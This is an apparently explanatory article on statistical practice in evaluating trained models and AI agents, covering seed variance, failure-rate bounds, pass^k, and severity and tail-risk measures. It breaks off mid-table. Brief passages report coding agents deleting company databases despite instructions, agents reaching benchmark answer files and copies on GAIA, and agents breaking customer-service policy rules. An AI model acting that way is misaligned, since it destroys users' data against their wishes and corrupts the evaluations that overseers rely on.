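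Some of the spread between runs does not reflect real differences in quality. Two equally good models make mistakes on different cases, so on a small test one of them will score higher by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this luck from real differences, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large, two sizes of an older language model. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. With the luck of the test set removed, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08. The seed therefore mattered much more for the larger model, which a single run of each could not have shown.

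### Equal scores, different behaviour

Models with nearly the same score on a standard test can still perform differently on other examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on simple pairs with subject and object swapped. In one such pair, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

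D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. For example, if both the shape and the texture of an object predict its label in the training pictures, a model can fit those pictures equally well using either, and the seed may determine which it relies on. The difference shows only on pictures where shape and texture predict different labels.

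With underspecification, the defect varies from run to run, and some runs may not have it. The chest drain defect, by contrast, would probably appear in every retrained model, because training on those X-rays rewarded recognising drains.

D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with 50 seeds. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A model's ordinary score barely predicted its score on pixelated pictures, so a developer could not have found the more robust models by picking the top scorers on the ordinary test. Averaging ordinary scores over seeds doesn't help either, because the developer has to test every trained model on the unusual inputs to see how they differ.

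### 2,124 training runs

In those experiments every model did its basic job. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, asked how often training fails to produce a usable model at all. Their unit of analysis is the "model recipe", meaning the data, settings, software, training procedure and starting model that a developer fixes in advance, but not the choices left to chance. Many people rerun recipes. A fine-tuning service applies one procedure to each customer's data, and a hospital may retrain a published model on its own patients. Model cards almost never include the results of other runs. Publishing the seed doesn't help people who rerun a recipe much, because the same seed can yield a different model on other hardware, and their data are usually different.

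Choi and colleagues fine-tuned nine language models, from 110 million to 15 billion parameters, to detect whether an answer to a question is hallucinated (made up). They combined each model with four training set sizes, from 100 to 2,000 examples, and ran each of the 36 resulting recipes 59 times. They scored every model on the same 500 cases by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct answers and on hallucinated ones, so guessing scores 0.50. They counted a model as failed if it scored below a performance bar of 0.70, and tolerated a failure rate of up to 10%.

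One recipe, the model RoBERTa-large with 2,000 examples, had a mean of 0.884, well above the bar, but 12 of its 59 runs missed the bar. Most runs scored about 0.97 and several were close to guessing, so almost none scored near the mean. Another recipe had a similar mean, 0.90, and no failures. At RoBERTa-large's failure rate, a researcher who trained three models would have about an even chance of seeing no failures. A customer might not notice a failed model either, because if a detector never flags anything, the customer may assume there was nothing to flag.

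The researchers then compared six rules that a reader might use to decide whether a recipe is safe to rerun:

| A recipe passes if | Passes, first 5 runs | Passes, all 59 runs | Of these, over 10% failed | Passes with over 10% failures in held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.0% |
| Median is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.3% |
| Low estimate of the mean is at least 0.70 | 25 | 27 | 15 | 45.7% |
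| Mean minus two standard deviations is at least 0.70 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 4.3% |
| At most 10% of runs failed | 19 | 12 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Upper bound on the failure rate is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.6% |

The "low estimate" is the 10th percentile of the bootstrapped means, which come from resampling the runs. For the last column, the researchers randomly split each recipe's runs into 29 for the decision and 30 held out, and repeated this 1,000 times.

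Under the mean rule, 27 recipes passed, but 15 of them failed too often. More runs would not have helped, because they make the estimate of the mean more precise, and the mean does not measure the failure rate. The rule based on two standard deviations worked well with 29 runs but is unreliable with five. A sample that small often contains no collapsed runs, which makes the standard deviation too low and lets more recipes pass on less evidence.

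Counting failures brings most of the improvement. With 59 runs, the simple count and the upper bound disagreed on only three recipes. With five runs, they differ sharply because the simple count equates no failures so far with no failures, and 19 recipes pass it.

The comparison is a slightly unfair test of reporting means, since a published mean isn't a claim that failures are rare. The failure rates also don't predict those of other recipes, because these were short training runs on small datasets, which are known to be unstable. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B for longer and at a lower learning rate, with some other changes, its failure rate fell from 21% to 2%. But whatever the typical failure rate is, a reader who saw only a mean above the bar could not have told a stable recipe from an unstable one.

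### How a recipe card works

Choi and colleagues propose that whoever does the training add a "recipe card" to the model card. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Name the scope: the base model, training data, procedure and software, which random choices vary between runs, and the data and score for the evaluation.
2. Set the performance bar.
3. Set the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest acceptable failure rate, and the error level $\delta$, the largest acceptable chance of passing a recipe that fails more often than that.
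4. Fix the number of runs $N$ before training starts, so that nobody can stop when the count happens to look good.
5. Train $N$ models with fresh seeds and count the $k$ that miss the bar, including any that the developer would normally throw away.
6. Calculate $U$, the upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with that count.
7. Record the claim as "established" if $U \le \varepsilon$ and as "not established" otherwise.

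The card also lists every run's score and names the people who chose the tolerance and those who accepted it.

The bound in step 6 is a standard one, due to Clopper and Pearson. If each run fails independently with probability $b$, the chance of at most $k$ failures in $N$ runs is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{N-j}.$$

This chance shrinks as $b$ grows, and $U$ is the largest $b$ for which it is still at least $\delta$. When there are no failures, only the first term is left. The condition becomes $(1-b)^N \ge \delta$, and so

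$$U = 1-\delta^{1/N}.$$

For 59 runs without a failure and $\delta = 0.10$, this gives $U = 0.038$. With 90% confidence, at most 3.8% of the recipe's runs fail. Five runs without a failure give $U = 0.37$, so the recipe could still fail a third of the time.

Requiring $U \le \varepsilon$ and solving for $N$ gives the smallest number of runs that could ever establish a claim:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

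That is 22 runs when $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.10, 59 when both are 0.05, and 459 when both are 0.01.

These minimums assume no failures. At the 10% settings, 59 runs leave room for two. One recipe in the experiment failed three times, a rate of 5%, but its bound was 0.110, so the claim was not established. RoBERTa-large failed 12 times and had a bound of 0.286. Readers should look at the counts as well as the verdict, which is the same for both, because the first recipe needs more runs and the second probably needs replacing. Even a recipe with a true failure rate of 5% has only a 43% chance of passing with 59 runs, and would need 128 runs for an 80% chance.

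The number of runs that fail depends heavily on where the bar is set. For RoBERTa-base with 500 examples, no run scored below 0.50, but 24 of 59 scored below 0.55 and 46 below 0.70. Publishers can therefore determine the verdict by choosing the bar, which is why Choi and colleagues suggest publishing cards at several bars. Chance also affects whether a score near the bar passes, since a score of 0.70 on 500 cases has a standard error of about two percentage points.

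The claim doesn't carry over to new data, so a customer with new data needs a new card. BERT-base had no failures in 59 runs on the original task. When the researchers retrained it with the same optimiser settings to detect hallucinations, it failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue and 5 of 29 on summaries. An outsider can rerun a recipe to check a suspicious card, but cannot confirm that the publisher counted every run.

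### Statistics that trim the worst runs

Better statistical practice doesn't always reveal failed runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended the interquartile mean. To calculate it, a researcher pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

The researchers had good reasons to recommend the interquartile mean. Most papers in the field reported 3 to 10 runs, because five runs on each of some 50 Atari video games took over 1,000 days of GPU time. A mean over so few runs can depend on one or two games. On the game James Bond, for instance, two systems scored more than 50 times the human reference level. The median avoids that problem, but it can stay the same even if a system scores zero on nearly half the games. It is also imprecise, and on one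 set of 26 games the researchers needed 50 to 100 runs to estimate it accurately. The interquartile mean resists extreme scores and has much narrower confidence intervals than the median, so researchers can use it to detect a real improvement with fewer runs.

But the lowest quarter of scores, which the interquartile mean discards, matters most to someone who wants to know how a rerun might go wrong. Applied to RoBERTa-large's 59 scores, the interquartile mean would drop the lowest 14, including all 12 failures, and come out at about 0.97. Agarwal and colleagues designed it to compare algorithms across many tasks, not to judge one recipe, but it has the same weakness when scores are pooled. Nearly a quarter of the pooled scores can be failures, and their only effect is to slightly change which good scores are averaged.

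The same paper also recommends performance profiles, which keep every score. For each score level $\tau$, the profile shows the fraction of runs that did better:

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_{m,n}>\tau],$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$, and the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. For RoBERTa-large, the curve would stand at 47/59, or 80%, at a score of 0.70, and readers with a different bar could read off their own failure rate. A profile over many tasks is harder to interpret. If a fifth of the scores are low, the system may always fail on one task in five, or it may fail on every task in one run out of five.

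Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also object to how researchers use error bars. They trained a common algorithm, PPO, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the runs failed, but the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them. Confidence intervals are worse at showing such failures, because they shrink towards zero width as the number of runs grows, while the share of failures stays the same.

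They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs. This range would have included the failed pendulums, but it can miss a failure that happens once in 25 runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) discusses tolerance intervals, which widen such a range when runs are few so that it covers a stated share of future runs with a stated confidence. Tanaka and Mahmood find this needlessly complicated for describing spread. For judging risk, the widening is probably worth the trouble, for the same reason that a recipe card uses $U$ instead of the raw failure rate.

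### When training is too expensive to repeat

Cost is a weak excuse for not repeating training runs of models like those in the recipe-card experiment. All 59 runs took under 7 minutes for BERT-base and about 2.6 hours for the 15-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B. For the largest models, cost is a serious objection. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. Doing each of those runs 22 times would have added over $10 billion. Doing each twice would have added only a tenth to the total, but two successes out of two give an upper bound of 68% on the failure rate, which is too high to be much use.

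A frontier developer also needs the number less. It releases one model to everybody, and testers can examine that model directly, whether or not its training run was lucky. Repeated runs matter more to customers who fine-tune the model and to researchers who claim that one training method beats another, but they often can't afford enough runs either. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the formula given earlier for speakers in an accent group to training runs in reinforcement learning. A researcher would need 16 runs of each method to support a claimed gain of 5 points, and about 99 to support a gain of 2 points.

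One option for researchers who can't repeat every experiment is to repeat only the most important one. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for most of its experiments and three seeds for the main one. All three runs showed gains on two language tests, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

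Another approach is to repeat only the last stage of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model that was 90% trained and finished it three times on different data. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the three models shared nine-tenths of their training, so any earlier problem would have affected them all. Repeating the last stage can still reveal large differences between runs. When D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a larger image model 30 times from one starting point, its accuracy varied about 20 times as much on low-contrast pictures as on ordinary ones.

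Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, can substitute for training with several seeds and needs no extra runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying the starting values in ten and the data order in the other ten. They found that benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between seeds also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run ($R^2$ of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order). *What Broke & Why* warns against using checkpoints to decide how many seeds a study needs, because the two kinds of variation are different quantities. The two papers can both be right, because checkpoints show which benchmarks are noisy but, since they all come from one seed, can't show how often another seed would fail.

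When a few runs are affordable, Bouthillier and colleagues advise changing as much as possible between them. If $k$ runs each have variance $\sigma^2$ but share some arbitrary choice, such as one split of the data, their scores have a correlation $\rho$, and the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The second part approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ as the number of runs grows. Varying the data split as well as the seed lowers $\rho$ with little extra computing. The ideal procedure repeats the whole search for good settings every time. In their experiments, varying both the split and the seed came close to this ideal with 51 times less computing.

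Finally, researchers can study small models in place of large ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 language-model training runs from scratch, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, but their accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds. The exceptions were two runs with sudden spikes in training loss, both at the largest size. The 40 runs at smaller sizes showed no sign of the problem. If the two exceptions count as failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at the largest size is 45%.

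## Scoring one attempt per task

Even after training, a model can give different results on the same task. An agent that grants a customer's refund on Monday may refuse the same refund on Tuesday, and a benchmark that allows one attempt per task records only one of the two outcomes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study that gave agents ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, criticizes the many papers that report only the single-attempt success rate. That rate often comes from one run through the benchmark, and few papers state how many attempts it is based on.

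### At least once, or every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Testers average both over the tasks. If the attempts are independent and task $i$ has a success chance of $p_i$, then pass@k is the mean of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ and pass^k is the mean of $p_i^k$. For $k=1$, both equal the ordinary success rate.

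The right metric depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A programmer with good automatic tests can let a model try ten times and keep whichever version passes, so pass@10 is the relevant figure. It is unsuitable for an airline agent that cancels bookings, because each failed attempt could cancel the wrong one.

A tester never sees $p_i$, only $c$ successes in $n$ attempts. The obvious estimate of pass^k, $(c/n)^k$, comes out too high on average. The standard method considers every way of picking $k$ of the $n$ attempts and counts the share of picks in which all succeeded, or at least one did:

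$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k:\ \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k:\ 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For example, five attempts with four successes form ten pairs, six of which contain only successes. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 0.60, whereas squaring the success rate gives 0.64. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1. Both formulas need at least $k$ attempts per task, so a benchmark with one attempt per task can't provide either measure for $k > 1$. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns developers against taking a high pass@k as a sign of what more training could achieve, because pass@k describes repeated attempts by the present model and neither predicts nor limits how a retrained model would do.

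Three hypothetical agents with the same 90% success rate show how much the mean leaves open:

| Success chance on each task | Mean | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.90 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Suppose many companies each give an agent one recurring job and check the first eight results. If the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any job, 57% of the companies will see at least one failure. If it instead always succeeds at 90% of the jobs and always fails at the rest, 90% of the companies will see no failures. The other 10% will see eight failures and know at once not to use it.

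If the mean is $a$, pass^k lies between $a^k$ and $a$. It is lowest when all tasks have the same success chance, and highest when the agent either always or never succeeds at each task. A reader who knows only that an agent scored 90% can conclude that its pass^8 is between 43% and 90%.

### From τ-bench to current agents

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a written policy. The agent passes if the database ends up in the correct state. Each attempt at a task starts from the same database and the same instructions to the simulated customer, and only the wording of the conversation varies. Some of the inconsistency between attempts may therefore come from the simulated customer, though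 real customers vary too.

According to Sierra, whose research team built the benchmark, early agents based on models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than half the tasks, and only about 25% when they had to solve the same task eight times. If the agents had had a 50% chance of solving each task, they would have solved only about 0.4% of tasks eight times in a row. They must have been dependable on some tasks and very poor on others.

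Current agents score higher, but the gap remains. *E-Bench* (2026) gave 11 models three attempts at tasks that require exact changes to a software product's data, with no partial credit. Kimi-K3 had the highest average, succeeding in 73.8% of attempts. It solved 87.6% of tasks at least once (pass@3) but only 58.8% all three times (pass^3), so its result varied between attempts on 29% of tasks. GPT-5.5 trailed Kimi-K3 by nearly 5 points on pass@3 but by 1.2 points on pass^3.

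Some researchers report the gap between the two measures, or a ratio. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a successor of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the ordinary success rate. Readers also need the success rate itself, because an agent that always fails has no gap. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% in all three. On another group, labelled "divert", both figures were zero. Of the 13 agents tested, 11 had a pass^3 of zero on that group, and the best scored 11%.

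When tasks have graded scores, pass^k also depends on the score chosen as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sets this bar at 0.75. Moving it to 0.70 or 0.80 left the ranking of models by pass^3 much the same (Kendall's tau of 0.89 and 0.93), but at 0.90, tau fell to 0.74. Pass^3 also gives no credit to an agent that improves from one success in three attempts to two. To detect such gains, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a standard test for paired data to compare the number of successes on each task before and after a change.

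### Fifteen models under varied conditions

Researchers can check whether a success was luck by repeating the task exactly or by changing the conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did both in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on GAIA and a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, each with one correct answer.

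Each agent made five attempts at every task, at temperature zero where the model allowed that setting. The researchers then had GPT-4o write five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but no loss of information. In another test, they gave each call to a tool a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In a third, they changed the format of the data the agents worked with, for instance by renaming fields and rewriting dates. After each task, the agent rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was of having succeeded. (The researchers also measured how often agents broke rules and how severely, but kept this out of their overall score.)

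Their measure of outcome consistency starts from the variance of a yes-or-no result. If a fraction $p$ of the attempts at a task succeed, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 0.25. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{0.25}=1-4p+4p^2=(2p-1)^2.$$

A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail. A four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The agent's score is the mean over all tasks.

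The preprint used an incorrect formula that overestimated the variance of every task with mixed results, according to the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the Princeton team's online dashboard. These tasks got negative scores, which the software set to zero, so four successes in five attempts counted as no more consistent than three. Several readers independently noticed the error, and the final paper uses $(2p-1)^2$.

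The new formula still overstates agents' consistency when attempts are few. If the true consistency is $C$, the expected score from $n$ attempts is $C+(1-C)/n$. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a true consistency of 0 but would score 0.20 on average with five attempts. Princeton's team deliberately chose a formula that describes the observed attempts rather than one that estimates what further attempts would show.

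### Two years of releases

The table gives GAIA results for six of the models, taken from Princeton's *Benchmark* page and its *Provider* page for Google. Prompt robustness is accuracy on the reworded requests divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between the agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

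| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
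| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, but Haiku is consistent because it nearly always fails. With five attempts per task, that score means that two attempts at the same task disagreed 10% of the time. Subtracting half of that from each model's accuracy gives its pass^2, the chance that two attempts both succeed, which was roughly 8% for Haiku and 74% for Flash. Outcome consistency can therefore stay flat even when models become much better for users.

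Consistency scores are more informative when models have similar accuracy. Two attempts by GPT-5.5 at the same GAIA task disagreed about a quarter of the time. Another of the 15 models had a consistency of 0.84 and an accuracy of 68.5%, less than 6 points from GPT-5.5's. A company would have a much harder time working out which tasks not to give GPT-5.5 than it would with the other model. Consistency also depends on the kind of work. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the average consistency of its results, actions and costs was 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench.

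Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between attempts. They also found that agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each attempt but in a different order. This is partly inevitable, because attempts that match in order must also match in kind.

Rewording the request sharply reduced some models' accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69, meaning its accuracy fell from 46.7% to about 32%. The newest models in the table lost between 9% and 14% of their accuracy. On τ-bench most leading models lost little, perhaps because an airline agent has so few possible actions that it can slightly misread a request and still choose the right one. An agent searching the open web can start looking for the wrong thing and continue.

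Technical faults did much less damage. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents cope with server errors but not with casual phrasing. One reason may be that the fault test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. Only $0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3$ of the calls, or about 2%, would then leave the agent with an error to handle.

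Calibration improved most clearly, at least on GAIA. On τ-bench all the models were overconfident, and only the newer Claude models did somewhat better. Discrimination on GAIA did not improve, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash it was close to chance. The difference between calibration and discrimination matters to a company that wants to send doubtful cases to a human. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the 20% that failed. On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved in newer models. Even so, for most of them, accepting only the most confident answers worked no better than accepting answers at random.

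Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The individual results support a narrower claim, that agents now fail much less often but their remaining failures are not much easier to foresee. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, is a poor guide to the size of the change. On GAIA it ranges only from 0.69 to 0.85 across models whose accuracy ranges from 12.9% to 79.2%. A model can get much of its score by failing consistently and tolerating mild faults. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which adopts many of the same measures, rejects a composite score and asks testers to set a minimum for each measure before testing.

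### Errors in the test and other limits

The τ-bench results cover 26 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50. Some had a wrong answer key, some rewarded agents for breaking the airline's policy, and some asked for flights on dates already past. These errors distort predictability scores as well as accuracy, because an agent that solves a task, says so with confidence and is then marked wrong looks overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26 sound ones, and its predictability score rose from 0.56 to 0.78.

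On GAIA, by contrast, agents could find the answers. The Princeton team discovered a file with the correct answer in a folder the agent could open. In many cases, agents had also gone straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team blocked access to both before producing the final results.

With only 26 tasks, small differences on τ-bench mean very little. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 80.8% differ by one success. The dashboard's τ-bench figures also seem to rest on three attempts per task, not the five the paper describes. For example, GPT-5.2's accuracy of 60.3% equals 47 successes in 78 attempts, and five attempts per task would make 130 attempts, where no number of successes gives that figure.

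Rabanser and colleagues point out that the two benchmarks they used cover a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A different scaffold could change the results considerably. Running models at temperature zero may also make them look more consistent than they are in practice, where developers often choose a higher temperature to get better answers.

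### Would enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

The problem shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, because a model that never fails is perfectly consistent. At 99% accuracy, pass^8 must lie between 92% and 99%, and at 99.9% between 99.2% and 99.9%, so two agents with the same accuracy can differ only slightly. At the 79.2% that Gemini 3.5 Flash reached on GAIA, pass^8 could be anything from 15% to 79%.

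Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfect model, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that developers keep making harder benchmarks. They add that high accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee robustness, because it doesn't measure performance when the same requests are reworded.

In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They concede that a straight line through their results would reach full reliability in three years, but they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. Both forecasts rest on 14 models released over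 18 months, so neither deserves much confidence. The required accuracy is much lower where a person reviews each result, as with coding assistants, and a brainstorming tool would be useless if it consistently produced the same ideas.

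## Counting every error alike, and measures of the worst cases

Repeated attempts show how often an agent fails, but a pass rate still treats all failures as equivalent, an assumption that Hutchinson and colleagues criticise. An image classifier loses as much accuracy for mistaking a terrier for a spaniel as for labelling a person as an animal. The usual measures for numerical predictions depend on the size of an error but not its direction, so a flood forecast that is a metre too low scores the same as one that is a metre too high, although only the first leaves people unprepared.

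F1, a common alternative to accuracy when the cases of interest are rare, has the same problem. For a medical test it equals

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{cases found}}{2\times\text{cases found}+\text{false alarms}+\text{missed cases}}.$$

False alarms and missed cases have equal weight in the formula. Suppose two programs each check the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer:

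| | Program X | Program Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 40 | 20 |
| False alarms | 20 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

X has higher accuracy than Y and the same F1 score. But Y finds 20 more cancers and raises 40 more false alarms, so Y is the better program if a missed cancer is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. Few doctors would put the ratio lower than that. Only 1% of the women have cancer, so a program that labelled every woman healthy would be 99% accurate.

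These measures are common. Of the 195 papers with model evaluations that Hutchinson and colleagues read, 76 reported accuracy or an error rate, and 74 reported F1 or a related measure.

### A missed cancer and a deleted database

A Google study, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, found that an AI system's AUC was 11.5 percentage points higher than the average of six radiologists. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* reproduces scans of two cancers from the comparison. The AI missed one, a dense mass that all six radiologists caught, and found the other, a small, irregular mass that all six missed. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often either happens. But the patient with the dense mass would have been better off with any of the six radiologists, despite the AI's much higher score. The study did report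 false alarms and missed cancers separately, so readers can decide how to weigh them.

The later study *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* found a similar pattern on a larger scale. When the researchers matched false alarm rates, an AI system and the first radiologist to read each scan caught nearly the same share of cancers (68.3% and 68.6%). Yet the AI gave its lowest risk score, 1 out of 10, to 26 of the 1,254 cancers. Radiologists had mostly missed these too, since screening caught only three and the other 23 came to light between screening rounds. Still, a clinic that saved time by leaving the lowest-risk scans unread would have missed those three, and the matched detection rates don't show this.

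The harm done by failures varies even more with agents. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live company database despite instructions not to. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. A benchmark might count neither deletion as a failure if its grader checked only whether the agent had finished the work.

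### Measuring severity in agents

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure the severity of errors in their tests of 15 models. They had GPT-4o read the record of each task and look for broken rules. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the rules required agents to charge and refund the right amounts, verify customers' identity, make no unauthorised changes, and refuse customers who pressed for exceptions to the airline's policy.

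The researchers calculated two scores. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. An agent that skips an identity check loses compliance even if the caller turns out to be the account holder, because an impostor could have used the same gap. The harm score covers only the tasks with a violation. Each gets a weight for its worst violation (0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high), and the score is 1 minus the average weight. Risk is then the product

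$$\text{risk}=(1-\text{compliance})\times(1-\text{harm score}),$$

or the chance of a violation times its average severity. The safety score is 1 minus the risk.

On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most of their remaining violations were of low or medium severity. That is encouraging, but the researchers ran at most 130 attempts per model. An agent with a 1% chance of doing something disastrous on each attempt would have about a one in four chance of completing all 130 without a disaster.

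Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon". An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well on average. They want companies to treat safety as a separate requirement that good scores elsewhere cannot offset.

The argument also applies to their safety score, because the product above is the mean severity over all tasks. The agent with a catastrophe in 1% of tasks would have a safety score of 0.99, and so would an agent that committed the mildest kind of violation in 4% of tasks. Their component scores differ, with a harm score of 0 for the first agent and 0.75 for the second, so readers need to look at compliance and harm separately to see the difference.

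The worst possible violation is also weighted only four times as heavily as the mildest. Suppose every failure of the hypothetical systems A and B is a violation, with the 1-unit failures rated low and the 1,000-unit failures rated high. A's risk would be 0.0125 and B's 0.0133. B would look only 6% worse than A, although its failures do 21 times as much harm.

### Quantile loss and CVaR

Banks and insurers have long used measures of the worst part of a distribution, and Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) bring them to machine learning in *Quantile Risk Control*. Let $F(x)$ be the share of cases with a loss of at most $x$. The quantile loss at level $\beta$, also called value at risk or VaR, is the smallest loss that at least a share $\beta$ of the cases do not exceed:

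$$q_\beta=\min\{x: F(x)\ge\beta\}.$$

At $\beta=0.99$ this is the 99th percentile. CVaR is the mean loss over the remaining cases, the worst $1-\beta$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta=\frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 q_p\,dp.$$

To find the CVaR over the worst 1% of 10,000 test cases, a tester sorts the cases by loss and averages the 100 largest losses. For A, all 100 come from 1-unit failures, so the CVaR is 1. For B, they come from the ten 1,000-unit failures and 90 of the 1-unit ones, so the CVaR is $(10\times1{,}000+90\times1)/100=100.9$.

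| Worst fraction of cases | Quantile loss, A | Quantile loss, B | CVaR, A | CVaR, B |
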